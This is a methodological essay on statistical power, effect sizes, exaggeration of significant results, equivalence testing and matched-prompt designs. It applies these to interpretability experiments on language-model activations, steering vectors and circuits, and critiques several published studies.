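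Averaging over tokens usually raises d. Suppose a single token's projection has a variance of 1.0, of which 0.04 is between prompts and 0.96 is between tokens of the same prompt. If the shift is 0.1 at every token, d is 0.1 for single tokens. Averaging 24 tokens reduces the variance to 0.04 + 0.96/24 = 0.08, which raises d to 0.35 and reduces the required sample to about 127 prompts per set. With longer prompts, d would approach 0.5, because averaging over tokens doesn't reduce the variance between prompts. Real gains are smaller because the projections of neighbouring tokens are correlated.

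Random sampling of replies lowers d in a similar way. With the variances in Miller's example, a difference of five percentage points gives a d of 0.10 if the researcher scores one sampled reply per prompt, and 0.17 if the researcher reads the probabilities from the model instead. The larger d cuts the number of prompts needed to a third.

The same data can give different values of d, depending on which standard deviation the raw difference is divided by. If blunt prompts have a standard deviation of 1.0 and polite ones 2.0, a raw difference of 0.1 is a d of 0.10 relative to the blunt group, 0.05 relative to the polite group and 0.06 with the two pooled equally. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation over a large body of ordinary text, which may be several times larger. With matched prompts, others use the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, which gives the paired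 effect size d_z. A reported d of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing which standard deviation was used.

### Comparing effects across interpretability studies

A psychologist who also works on interpretability has argued that effect sizes are meaningful only in context, using an imagined study of school lunches as an example. Researchers assign 40 schools of 100 pupils each to larger or smaller lunches and compare exam results. Across individual pupils, the correlation between extra calories and exam results might be 0.05, equivalent to a d of 0.1. If the researchers first average the results within each school, the correlation might be 0.20, equivalent to a d of about 0.4. The benefit of the lunches is the same in both analyses, but averaging removes most of the differences between individual pupils. A more reliable exam or a larger helping would also raise the correlation.

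Inside a model, too, correlations tend to be stronger for data pooled over many tokens than for single tokens. They can also be stronger for the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features) than for individual neurons. So a moderately accurate probe that uses one token may be a more impressive result than a more accurate probe that uses the whole response. Ranking the two by accuracy or by d would favor the second probe because it has more data per example.

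Cohen's d is still useful for comparing directions tested on the same prompts, at the same layer and with the same averaging. The direction with the larger d separates the conditions better. Comparisons between studies also need the raw difference and the standard deviation, so that readers can tell which of them changed.

### Revising the benchmarks or keeping them

Some critics of Cohen's benchmarks have proposed alternatives. Brysbaert, cited by Lakens, recommends 0.4 as the default effect size in psychology because it is the average in replication projects and several meta-analyses. Others have derived small, medium and large values from the published effects in a particular field. Funder and Ozer call a correlation of 0.2 medium and 0.3 large, which correspond to a d of about 0.41 and 0.63. Sawilowsky kept Cohen's three values and added "very small" at 0.01, so an effect of 0.1 lies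 between very small and small on his scale.

Lakens rejects all of these as a basis for power calculations. Effects vary so much within a field that an average is a poor guide to the next study, and published averages are probably too high because significant results are easier to publish. He reports that Cohen came to regret proposing benchmarks. Vanhove's objection applies equally to the old and new numbers, since any table of typical d values mixes values that are high because the effect is large with values that are high because the sample is narrow.

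Cohen defended his benchmarks on practical grounds. Someone working with a new measure may know neither the likely difference nor the standard deviation, and with his handbook they could posit a value of d directly instead of giving up on the calculation. He also pointed out that the 0.05 significance level is just as arbitrary as the benchmarks. Positing d directly seems well suited to projections, because their units have no obvious meaning.

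The defence is weaker for experiments on models, where pilot data are usually easy to collect. Running 100 prompts gives the standard deviation to within about 7%, if the projections follow a bell curve. The benchmarks are still useful for a rough budget before any data exist, or when replies need expensive human ratings. In that case 0.2 is a safer starting point than 0.5, because Cohen expected effects in new areas of research to be small. Once a pilot has supplied the standard deviation, researchers still have to decide, without help from a benchmark, how large a raw difference would matter.

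Looking at the raw difference and the noise separately also suggests ways to save examples. Vanhove simulates a study of two variables with a correlation of 0.3. With 20 people chosen at random, the power is 26%. Screening 100 people on the first variable and keeping only the ten highest and ten lowest raises the power to 65%, and screening 500 to keep 20 raises it to about 90%. A researcher could similarly rate many prompts for politeness and pay for human ratings of the replies only at the two extremes. This assumes that the effect grows steadily with politeness, which the researcher can't check with only twenty extreme prompts.

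### When an effect of 0.1 matters

With enough examples, almost any two sets of prompts differ significantly. A study with 100,000 prompts per set has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.0125, and at that effect size the best threshold classifies 50.3% of prompts correctly. Polite prompts are often longer than blunt ones, and a slight difference in length or punctuation could easily produce a shift of that size. Cohen (1990), in *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, complains that researchers routinely read "significant" as "important" or "large", when it means only that the effect is not zero. An effect of 0.1 is probably of little interest if it turned up in a search through a huge dataset, nobody predicted it, and it has no known consequence.

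An effect of this size can matter if it accumulates. In the 1988 handbook, Cohen retells a calculation by the psychologist Robert Abelson, who asked colleagues and students how much of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in batting skill. Their median guess was 25%. The answer was about 0.3%, close to the 0.25% of variance that a d of 0.1 explains. Skill still matters over a season because players bat hundreds of times. Averaging the projections of 100 independent prompts similarly reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so batches of 100 polite and 100 blunt prompts differ by a d of 1.0, and the best threshold classifies a batch correctly 69% of the time. This works only if the shift recurs across prompts and the noise is independent between them. Repeating one prompt 100 times would not average out that prompt's fixed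 quirks.

A small shift in the mean can also cause a large relative change in how often extreme values occur. Suppose a monitor flags any prompt whose projection is more than three standard deviations above the blunt mean. The shift is too small to see on a graph of the two distributions, but if both are normal that far out, the monitor flags about 13.5 in 10,000 blunt prompts and 18.7 in 10,000 polite ones, an increase of about 38%.

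Finally, some claims are about whether any effect exists. If researchers say they have removed all information about politeness from a layer, a reliable difference of 0.1 shows that they have not, even if what remains has no practical use.

### Setting a smallest effect of interest

Lakens considers an explicit smallest effect of interest the strongest justification for a sample size. Researchers can choose this effect from a theory or from practical consequences, whereas they can only guess the true effect beforehand, so they will know the study's power to detect the effect they chose. The choice may be subjective. Lakens imagines one researcher who finds effects below 0.3 meaningless and another who is still interested in effects just above 0.1, and suggests starting by asking colleagues which effects they would consider too small.

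Whether an effect is large enough to matter is easier to judge in raw units. For example, an experiment might measure the logit difference between two answers, "yes" and "no". Considering only those two, the probability of "yes" is the logistic function of the logit difference. If the researchers decide that the smallest change they care about is from 50% to 55%, that is a change of 0.20 logits. This change is equally important however much the logit difference varies across prompts, but its d depends on that variation. If a pilot shows a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts, d is 0.1 and the study needs 1,571 prompts per group. If the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 0.4 and 100 prompts per group are enough.

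The starting probability also matters. The same increase of 0.20 logits raises a probability of 50% to 55%, but one of 5% only to about 6%. An increase from 5% to 6% is negligible for a harmless preference between two words, but if a dangerous behaviour becomes a fifth more frequent, that may be well worth detecting.

A projection has no such units, but researchers can use an intervention to convert it into logits. They add the direction to the activations in small amounts and measure how the output responds. If one unit of projection raises the logit difference by 0.5 on average, the shift of 0.1 in the running example corresponds to 0.05 logits, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 51%. A change of 0.20 logits would require a shift of 0.4, and with a standard deviation of 1.0 the researchers could test for that with 100 prompts per set instead of 1,571. The conversion assumes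 that the output responds in proportion to the amount added, so the amounts should be about as large as the differences that occur naturally between prompts.

The researchers should settle on the 0.20-logit threshold before they compare the two sets, because once they have seen a significant shift of 0.1, they can easily find reasons to consider it interesting.

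## What a study with few examples can show about a small effect

Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,571 prompts per set, but many experiments on activations have 20, 50 or 100. With so few, a test in the running example has only 6% to 11% power. Most small studies will therefore miss the effect, and the few that find it will give a misleading estimate of its size.

### When the result is significant

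With 20 prompts per set, the difference between the means has a standard error of √(2/20), or 0.316, and the t-test rejects the null hypothesis only beyond 2.02 standard errors. A significant result therefore requires an observed d above 0.64, over six times the true value of 0.1.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives two measures of how misleading a statistically significant result is likely to be. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. Both describe what would happen if researchers repeated the same design many times, given an assumed true effect.

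In the example, the true difference is 0.1/0.316 = 0.316 standard errors. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.) Using 1.96 as the threshold for simplicity,

significant with the right sign: 1 − Φ(1.96 − 0.316) = 0.050

significant with the wrong sign: Φ(−1.96 − 0.316) = 0.011

The Type S error rate is the second number divided by the sum of the two, or about 19%. Nearly one in five significant results would wrongly suggest that polite prompts have lower projections.

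The exaggeration ratio is easiest to find by simulation. A program draws many estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.316, keeps the significant ones and averages their absolute values. The average is about 0.75, so the exaggeration ratio is about 7.5. The table gives the same quantities for larger samples. Its significance thresholds come from the t-test, and its last two columns use the normal approximation.

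| Prompts per set | Power if d = 0.1 | Smallest significant d | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.1% | 0.64 | 7.5 | 19% |
| 50 | 7.9% | 0.40 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 0.28 | 3.4 | 4% |
| 200 | 16.9% | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,571 | 80% | 0.07 | 1.1 | about 1 in a million |

As the number of prompts grows, wrong signs among significant results become rare fairly quickly, while exaggeration of the effect takes longer to shrink. With 100 prompts per set, a significant result almost always has the right sign, but the estimated effect is still more than three times too large on average.

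The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting the significant results. Across all studies with 20 prompts per set, the estimates average 0.1, the true effect. If 79 researchers each ran one such study and reported the difference regardless of its p-value, the average of their results would be about as precise as a single study with 1,571 prompts per set. If they published only the significant results, readers would see about five, most near 0.75 and perhaps one with the opposite sign. Choosing the layer with the largest effect exaggerates the estimate further.

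Gelman and Carlin developed the method in response to a claim, based on a study of 2,972 people, that attractive parents have more daughters. Among the first-born children of the most attractive parents, 56% were girls, compared with 48% in the other groups (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 percentage points. Earlier research on human births had found differences of about one point for most factors, and of up to three points in poverty and famine. Nearly 3,000 people are too few to detect a one-point difference reliably. If that were the true difference, 4.9% of such studies would find a significant difference in the right direction and 1.1% in the wrong one. A significant estimate would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large. These figures are almost the same as those for 20 prompts per set, because the true effect is about 0.3 standard errors in both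 cases.

Their other example is a survey that found a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Polls show that voters rarely change their minds during a campaign, so they took two points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference is two points, a standard error of 8.1 points gives a power of 6%, a Type S error rate of 24% and an exaggeration ratio of 9.7.

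A significant result is weaker evidence of a real effect when the study had little power, though a common misconception is that it is stronger. If 100 studies tested a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations and another 100 tested no difference, all with 20 prompts per set, about six of the first group and five of the second would be significant. A reader who saw only the significant results would have almost no basis for telling real effects from false ones. With 1,571 prompts per set, about 80 of the first group and five of the second would be significant.

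### Which true effect to assume

All these calculations depend on the assumed true effect, which can't come from the study itself. Suppose the researcher observes a d of 0.75 with 20 prompts per set and treats it as the true effect. The study would then seem to have had a respectable power of about 65%. A replication planned from the same d would use 29 prompts per set, but its real power would be about 7%.

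Gelman and Carlin take the assumed effect from earlier research, but caution that published estimates are often too large. They also advise against assuming the smallest effect that would matter. If a five-point difference in the proportion of girls were the smallest anyone cared about, assuming it would make the study of parents look much better than it was, because a difference that large is implausible. Researchers can still use a smallest effect of interest to choose a sample size, since that choice depends on what they want to be able to detect. To interpret a finished study, they need to assume an effect that is likely to be true.

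In experiments on activations, there may be no earlier estimates for a particular direction and layer, so Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of values for the true effect. With 20 prompts per set and a true d of 0.05, the exaggeration ratio is about 15 and almost a third of significant results have the wrong sign. With a true d of 0.3, the ratio is 2.6 and 1% have the wrong sign. A significant estimate can be treated as roughly the right size only if the true effect is around 0.9. A researcher who reports a d of 0.75 from such a study should therefore explain why effects that large are plausible for this measurement.

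Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, writes that he would not typically use Type M and Type S error calculations directly, because he doesn't want to summarize results by their statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising because the 2014 article recommends them both before and after data collection. The calculations are most useful to a reader who suspects that results were selected for reporting by their significance, and less useful to a researcher who reports every estimate with its confidence interval.

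### Small test sets in language processing

Language-technology researchers had the same problem with accuracy scores. In 2020, Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks used to compare new models. They gathered 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers, including 57 claims to have beaten the best previous result. For each task, they estimated the smallest detectable gain in accuracy, given how often two good models would agree on an answer.

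On the three smallest test sets, the gains that researchers had reported were well below the smallest gain that could be detected. An experiment on MRPC, which had 1,725 pairs of sentences to check for the same meaning, could detect a gain of 1.62 percentage points, but the average reported gain was 0.63. On SST-2, which had 1,821 sentences to classify as positive or negative, the smallest detectable gain was 1.02 points and the average reported gain was 0.57. WNLI had only 147 items, so a gain had to be 5.26 points to be detected. The best model already scored 94.5%, so a new model would have had to get almost every item right. On a task with about 391,000 pairs of questions, the smallest detectable gain was 0.11 points, below the average reported gain of 0.36.

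Most of the 14 papers gave no significance test on the test data, so Card and colleagues predicted what such tests would have shown. They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant. These figures are rough because the team had to use other comparisons to predict the size of each improvement and how often the models agreed. They expected later gains to be even smaller and warned that even a significant gain on a set like MRPC would probably be exaggerated. In machine translation, they found that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches reference translations.

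The models in that survey are long out of date, but researchers studying activations can easily make the same comparison between the minimum detectable effect and the effects reported in similar studies. If the reported effects are smaller, the next study of the same size will probably either miss the effect or overestimate it.

### When the result is not significant

In the running example, about 94% of studies with 20 prompts per set would find no significant difference. The estimates from those studies would be weak evidence even of the effect's direction, because about 39% of them would have the wrong sign.

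A p-value alone can't show whether a nonsignificant result is informative. Suppose one study has 20 prompts per set and observes a difference of 0.1, while another has 20,000 per set and observes a difference of 0.0032. Both have a p-value of 0.75. The small study's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.74, so its data are compatible with no effect, with the true effect of 0.1, and with a medium effect by Cohen's standard in either direction. The large study's interval runs from −0.016 to 0.023, which excludes 0.1.

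Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, recommend reading a confidence interval as the values that the data do not rule out. If all of these values are close to zero, the true effect is probably close to zero. If they range widely, the study leaves the size of the effect uncertain, and reporting that "we found no effect of politeness at this layer" would be misleading. A more accurate report would give the interval and mention that effects of up to 0.7 remain possible.

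### Ruling out an effect of 0.1

Sometimes a researcher wants to show that an effect is negligible, for instance that editing a model hasn't changed its representation of politeness. An ordinary test can't show this, because its null hypothesis is that there is no effect, and a small study will usually fail to reject it. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin Δ in advance and tests the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least Δ in either direction. The data support the claim that the effect is smaller than Δ only if they reject this hypothesis.

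The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that the difference is Δ or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −Δ or less. Both hypotheses must be rejected to conclude that the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. Hoenig and Heisey explain that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

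Suppose the margins are ±0.1 and a study with 2,000 prompts per set observes a difference of 0.03, with a standard error of 0.0316. The estimate is 0.07 (2.2 standard errors) below the upper margin and 0.13 (4.1 standard errors) above the lower margin. Both distances exceed the one-sided threshold of 1.645 standard errors, so the study rules out a difference of 0.1 or more in either direction. Equivalently, the 90% interval, from −0.022 to 0.082, lies within the margins.

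A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. With 10,000 prompts per set and an observed difference of 0.04, the 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.063, so the effect is clearly greater than zero but smaller than 0.1.

To find the number of prompts needed, assume that the true difference is zero. For 80% power, the estimate must fall within Δ − 1.645 standard errors of zero in 80% of studies. Since 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard errors of its centre, Δ must equal 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors. This gives

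n per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / Δ² ≈ 17.1 / Δ²

where Δ is in units of the standard deviation. A margin of 0.1 takes about 1,713 prompts per set, slightly more than the 1,571 needed to detect an effect of 0.1. If the true difference is 0.05, the estimate has less room below the upper margin and the study needs about 4,950 per set.

With fewer than about 540 prompts per set, the 90% interval is wider than the range from −0.1 to 0.1, so the test can't succeed even if the observed difference is exactly zero. With 80% power, a study can rule out only effects of at least 0.93 with 20 prompts per set, 0.59 with 50, and 0.41 with 100.

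### Why power computed from the observed effect adds nothing

After a non-significant result, a reviewer may ask what power the study had. Researchers commonly respond by putting the observed effect into the power formula as if it were the true effect. The result is called observed power, and some statistics programs print it automatically. Hoenig and Heisey listed 19 applied journals with articles that recommended power calculations after an experiment, and two of those journals requested them as a matter of policy.

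Observed power depends only on the p-value and the significance level, so it contains no new information. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, using the normal approximation:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 47% |
| 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 6% |

A result that just reaches significance has an observed power of about 50%, because if the true effect equaled the estimate, half of repeated estimates would fall above the threshold and half below. A non-significant result has lower observed power. In tests like these, nobody can therefore cite high observed power as evidence that an effect the test missed is absent.

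The argument also ranks studies in the wrong order. A result with p = 0.06 has an observed power of 47%, compared with 6% for a result with p = 0.75. Someone who takes a non-significant result with high power as evidence of no effect would conclude that the first study gives stronger evidence, although its data are much less compatible with the null hypothesis. The two studies with p = 0.75 above, with 20 and 20,000 prompts per set, both have an observed power of 6%, although only the larger one excludes an effect of 0.1.

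If the effect is chosen independently of the data, its power calculation is equally valid before and after the experiment. For example, a study with 20 prompts per set has 6% power to detect a difference of 0.1, whenever the calculation is done. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues similarly that power analysis after data collection is not automatically invalid, and objects to treating calculations made beforehand as always desirable and later ones as suspect.

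A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a true effect as large as the minimum detectable effect, or larger, even when that minimum is calculated properly. The minimum describes the study's design, while the confidence interval shows which effects the data rule out. With 200 prompts per set, the minimum detectable effect is 0.28. If the observed difference is 0.19, the result is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.39 and so includes 0.28. Hoenig and Heisey construct a case in which the data don't refute a value that the study had a 97% chance of detecting.

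If researchers claimed equivalence because a high-power test was not significant, more precise data would make it harder to show that the effect is negligible. The observed difference must be below 0.070 with 1,571 prompts per set, but below 0.020 with 20,000, because the threshold for significance falls. The equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 becomes easier to pass with more data, as it should. It allows an observed difference of up to 0.041 with 1,571 prompts per set and 0.084 with 20,000.

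### Two null results from inside language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest effect its test could detect. The researchers asked whether models use different computations to copy rare and common tokens. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and must continue with D. In five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that can do most of the task. In each model, they ran three searches for each of four token-frequency bands and three for a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits in total. Circuits from different bands contained somewhat different connections, as they would if the model had a specialized mechanism for each band.

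If it did, a circuit should do better on its own band than circuits from other bands do. There were 15 such comparisons for each model. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.019 to 0.039, depending on the model. According to the paper, the smallest accuracy advantage that a one-sided test could detect with 80% power was therefore between 0.013 and 0.026. These limits are about two thirds of a standard deviation, so the test had only about a 10% chance of detecting a standardized effect of 0.1. But because the differences varied so little, an effect of that size would be less than half a percentage point of accuracy, which would hardly matter here. The paper describes the calculation as approximate because the 15 comparisons share circuits and are not independent.

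Bayat Makou and colleagues did find a difference in a related test, where they took the connections that the search had selected for only one band and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. In all five models, accuracy rose significantly more on that band than on the others, by 0.016 to 0.029. They attribute the difference to how they switched off the remaining connections, which was to replace the values passing through them with values from a corrupted input. When they set these values to zero instead, the difference was at most 0.012. When they replaced them with averages, it was not significant in any model.

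This is weak evidence that the advantage disappears. With the values set to zero, the three larger models almost stopped working, and the added connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004, so a gap could hardly appear. When averages were used instead, the estimated gap in those models was between 0.05 and 0.07, which was larger than the original gap but too noisy to be significant.

The sizes of the effects are stronger evidence against specialization. The connections selected for one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped that band, so any specialized benefit was a small part of the total. The researchers also ran the same analysis on small models they had trained to use two different mechanisms, and it detected the difference. This positive control shows that the method can detect at least one known kind of effect, but not that it would detect a much smaller one.

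Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, report a null result that low power can't explain. They divided the layers of each of eight models into three segments, with boundaries where the activations seemed to change abruptly, and measured how much the output changed when they added noise to each segment. As a control, they repeated this with 20 random placements of the boundaries. A permutation test comparing the detected boundaries with the random ones gave p = 1.00 in all eight models. They attribute this result to insufficient power with 20 trials and describe the importance of the detected boundaries as unconfirmed.

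Low power makes small p-values rare, but it doesn't push every p-value to 1. Even with no effect, they would be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. The summary figures also conflict with the p-values. In Llama-2-7B, the total change in output was 3.17 with the real boundaries and averaged 1.71 with the random ones. If p is the share of random placements with at least as large a change, a value of 1.00 would require all 20 to reach 3.17, which is impossible if they average 1.71. If p is instead the share with a change no larger than the real one, a value of 1.00 is impossible in Llama-2-13B, where the average for the random placements was higher than the real value.

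The study's power estimates, which range from under 5% to about 70%, are based on the observed effects, so they have the weakness that Hoenig and Heisey describe. They are also inconsistent with the stated sample sizes. For the largest effect, a d of 1.68 in Qwen1.5-14B, the paper gives 14 trials as enough for 80% power, yet the study used 20 trials and its highest power estimate is about 70%. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 50 trials in future work. More trials would allow smaller p-values, since the lowest possible value with 20 random placements is 1/21, or 0.048, if the real placement counts as one of the 21. But someone should check how the test computes its p-values before running more trials.

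## How matched prompts reduce the number of examples needed

Much of the noise in the running example is unrelated to politeness, because blunt and polite questions also differ in topic, length and vocabulary, which can all change the projection. In a paired design, the researcher matches each prompt with one that differs in only one feature and subtracts one measurement from the other, so whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out. For example, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. A pair can also be the same prompt run with and without an intervention.

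### How the correlation within pairs changes the sample size

Suppose the projections have a standard deviation of σ in both conditions, and the two projections in a pair have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their difference is

variance of (B − A) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Pairing does not change the mean difference δ, only the noise around it. Dividing δ by the standard deviation of the differences gives the paired effect size:

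d_z = δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) = d / √(2(1 − ρ))

The differences form a single group, which the researcher compares with zero, so the one-group formula applies:

number of pairs = 7.85 / d_z² = 15.7 × (1 − ρ) / d²

The number of pairs needed is the number of prompts per set in the unpaired design multiplied by 1 − ρ. The table shows this number for d = 0.1. Using a t-test instead of the normal approximation adds about two pairs.

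| Correlation within pairs (ρ) | SD of the differences, if σ = 1 | d_z | Pairs, simple formula | Pairs, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.07 | 1,570 | 1,572 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 785 | 787 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 157 | 159 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 16 | 18 |

In the earlier example where topic explained 99% of the variance, two prompts on the same topic would have a correlation of 0.99. Matching prompts by topic saves about as many prompts as restricting the study to one topic, but 18 pairs can each have a different topic, so the conclusion covers the whole range of topics the researcher sampled from.

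Matched prompts reduce the number of examples needed only if the statistical test also uses the pairing. Suppose an ordinary two-group test is run on 157 pairs with a correlation of 0.9. The test uses a standard error of 0.113, although the true one is 0.036, so the observed difference would have to exceed 0.22 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.1, about one study in 3,000 would reach significance, compared with about 80% of studies if the data were analysed as pairs.

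Correlations vary in real data. Miller uses a correlation of 0.5 as an example for two models that answer the same benchmark questions, which would halve the number of questions needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons because they add power without new data. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured the gain for vision models that classified both an original image and an altered version of it. The study divided the variance of the paired differences by the sum of the two separate variances, a ratio that equals 1 − ρ when the variances are equal. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the ratio was about one third for digital corruptions, but 0.55 and 0.87 for two sets of real-world changes. When answers were scored by the probability of the correct class, the ratio for digital corruptions was only 0.20, so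 right-or-wrong scoring lost part of the benefit of pairing.

Sampling replies at random also limits the correlation. In Miller's example from the first section, the variance between prompts is 1/12 and the variance within a prompt is 1/6. If two conditions have identical probabilities on every prompt, and the researcher samples one reply per prompt in each condition, the correlation between the scores is (1/12) / (1/4), or one third. Averaging ten replies per prompt raises it to 0.83, and reading the probabilities directly raises it to 1.

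A negative correlation makes pairing worse than using separate prompts. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) lists a correlation of −0.85 from a psychology experiment in which people rated pleasant and unpleasant images. People who rated the pleasant images very positively also tended to rate the unpleasant ones very negatively. With that correlation, detecting a d of 0.1 would take about 2,900 pairs. Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" could also produce a negative correlation if some subjects amplify the emotion in both directions.

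### An effect of 0.1 may be d or d_z

A standardized effect of 0.1 reported from matched prompts may be either d or d_z. If it is d, the number of pairs needed for a replication depends on the correlation ρ and could be 18 or 1,572. If it is d_z, the replication needs about 785 pairs whatever ρ is, because d_z already includes the correlation.

Confusing d_z with d can leave a study badly underpowered. If the true d_z is 0.1 but a researcher enters it into a power calculator as d, with a correlation of 0.9, the calculator corrects for the correlation a second time and returns about 159 pairs, which give a power of only 24%. Brysbaert shows the same problem with an effect of 0.4 in G\*Power. The program gives a sample size of 8 participants with a correlation of 0.95 and 52 with a correlation of 0.5, because it treats the 0.4 as d. A user who meant d_z needs 52 in both cases.

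Brysbaert also gives an invented dataset in which the two measures differ by a factor of three. Ten people recognise words that follow either a related or an unrelated word, and they are 17 milliseconds faster on average after a related one. The standard deviation across people is about 55 milliseconds in each condition, which gives a d of 0.31. But people who are slow in one condition are also slow in the other (ρ = 0.95), so the differences have a standard deviation of only 17.7 milliseconds and d_z is 0.96.

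Researchers disagree about which measure describes the size of an effect. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, cites critics who call d_z an overestimate because the correlation within pairs makes an effect easier to detect without making it larger. He generally recommends d_z for power calculations and a measure based on the ordinary standard deviations for comparing studies, though he defends reporting d_z when the question is about changes within individuals. For activations, d is the relevant measure for a monitor that sees one prompt at a time, because it must separate the conditions without a matched prompt to subtract. d_z better describes changes within pairs, such as how much a prompt's projection shifts when the question is reworded politely.

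The simplest solution is to report both. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, does this where the data allow. If a paper gives only a paired t-value and the number of pairs, a reader can recover d_z by dividing t by √n. For example, a t of 2.5 from 100 pairs means a d_z of 0.25.

### Why interventions pair so well

A researcher can run a language model twice on the same prompt and change only a single internal value, whereas a medical researcher can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. In the activation patching example with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt once with the copied activations and once without. The text and the weights are the same both times, so any difference between the outputs comes from the patch.

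Each prompt's own starting level cancels exactly, so the only remaining noise is the variation in the effect from prompt to prompt. If the effects have a mean of δ and a standard deviation of τ, then d_z = δ/τ and

number of prompts = 7.85 × τ² / δ²

In the earlier example, detecting a change of 0.20 in a logit difference took 1,571 prompts per group when the logit difference had a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts. Suppose the change comes from a steering vector whose effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. If the researcher runs every prompt with and without the vector, the required sample size depends on the standard deviation of the effect instead of that of the logit difference, so d_z is 0.20/0.4 = 0.5 and 34 prompts are enough.

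If the effect did not vary at all, one prompt would be enough to measure it exactly. This does happen when researchers add a vector at one layer and measure the projection onto the same vector at that layer, since the projection then rises by the same amount for every prompt. But this is only arithmetic and reveals nothing about the model. The effects on later layers and on the output are the ones worth measuring, and they can vary greatly. (The same is true of the connections in circuits.)

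### How often steering works backwards

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this variation in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one aspect of an AI assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, they built seven versions of the steering vector from 250 training examples, each with a different prompt format, and tested them on 500 other prompts. On every test prompt, they compared the logit difference between the two answers with and without the vector. A positive change meant the model had moved towards the intended behaviour.

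All seven versions had a positive effect when averaged over the datasets, but steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of all prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern in 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. In several of those, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the prompts.

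If the effects follow a bell curve, the share that moves the wrong way gives d_z directly. Zero lies d_z standard deviations below the mean, so

share moving the wrong way = Φ(−d_z)

| Share moving the wrong way | d_z | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.88 | 5 |
| one third | 0.43 | 45 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 125 |
| 45% | 0.13 | 499 |
| 46% | 0.10 | 787 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

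An experiment would therefore need only about 45 prompts to show that a steering vector's average effect is positive, even if the vector worked backwards on a third of prompts. With 500 test prompts, Braun and colleagues could detect a positive average in any single dataset unless more than about 45% of prompts moved the wrong way. At a d_z of 0.1, 46% of prompts move the wrong way, so the direction of the change on any single prompt is close to random even though the average effect is real.

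The conversion is only a rough guide, because the effects often don't follow a bell curve. Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of prompts in some of the datasets where steering worked poorly, and in some cases one cluster moved the wrong way. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 1 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Then d_z is 0.35 and the study needs about 65 prompts, not the 45 that the conversion gives. If the drop on the rest is only 0.1, about 8 prompts are enough by the formula. If the drop is 2, the average effect is zero. The share moving the wrong way is one third in all three cases, so when the individual differences are available, it is better to calculate d_z from their mean and standard deviation.

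An intervention can have a significant average effect without being reliable, so it helps to also report the fraction of individual differences that are positive. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of models that read bar charts, reports both this fraction and the mean difference between two conditions.

### Adjusting for known sources of variation

Some of the variation between prompts comes from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues used datasets that label the two answers A and B, or Yes and No, and they randomised which label went with the intended behaviour. Steering still worked better towards one label than the other, and which one depended on the dataset. In some datasets, this difference explained much of the variance in the effect.

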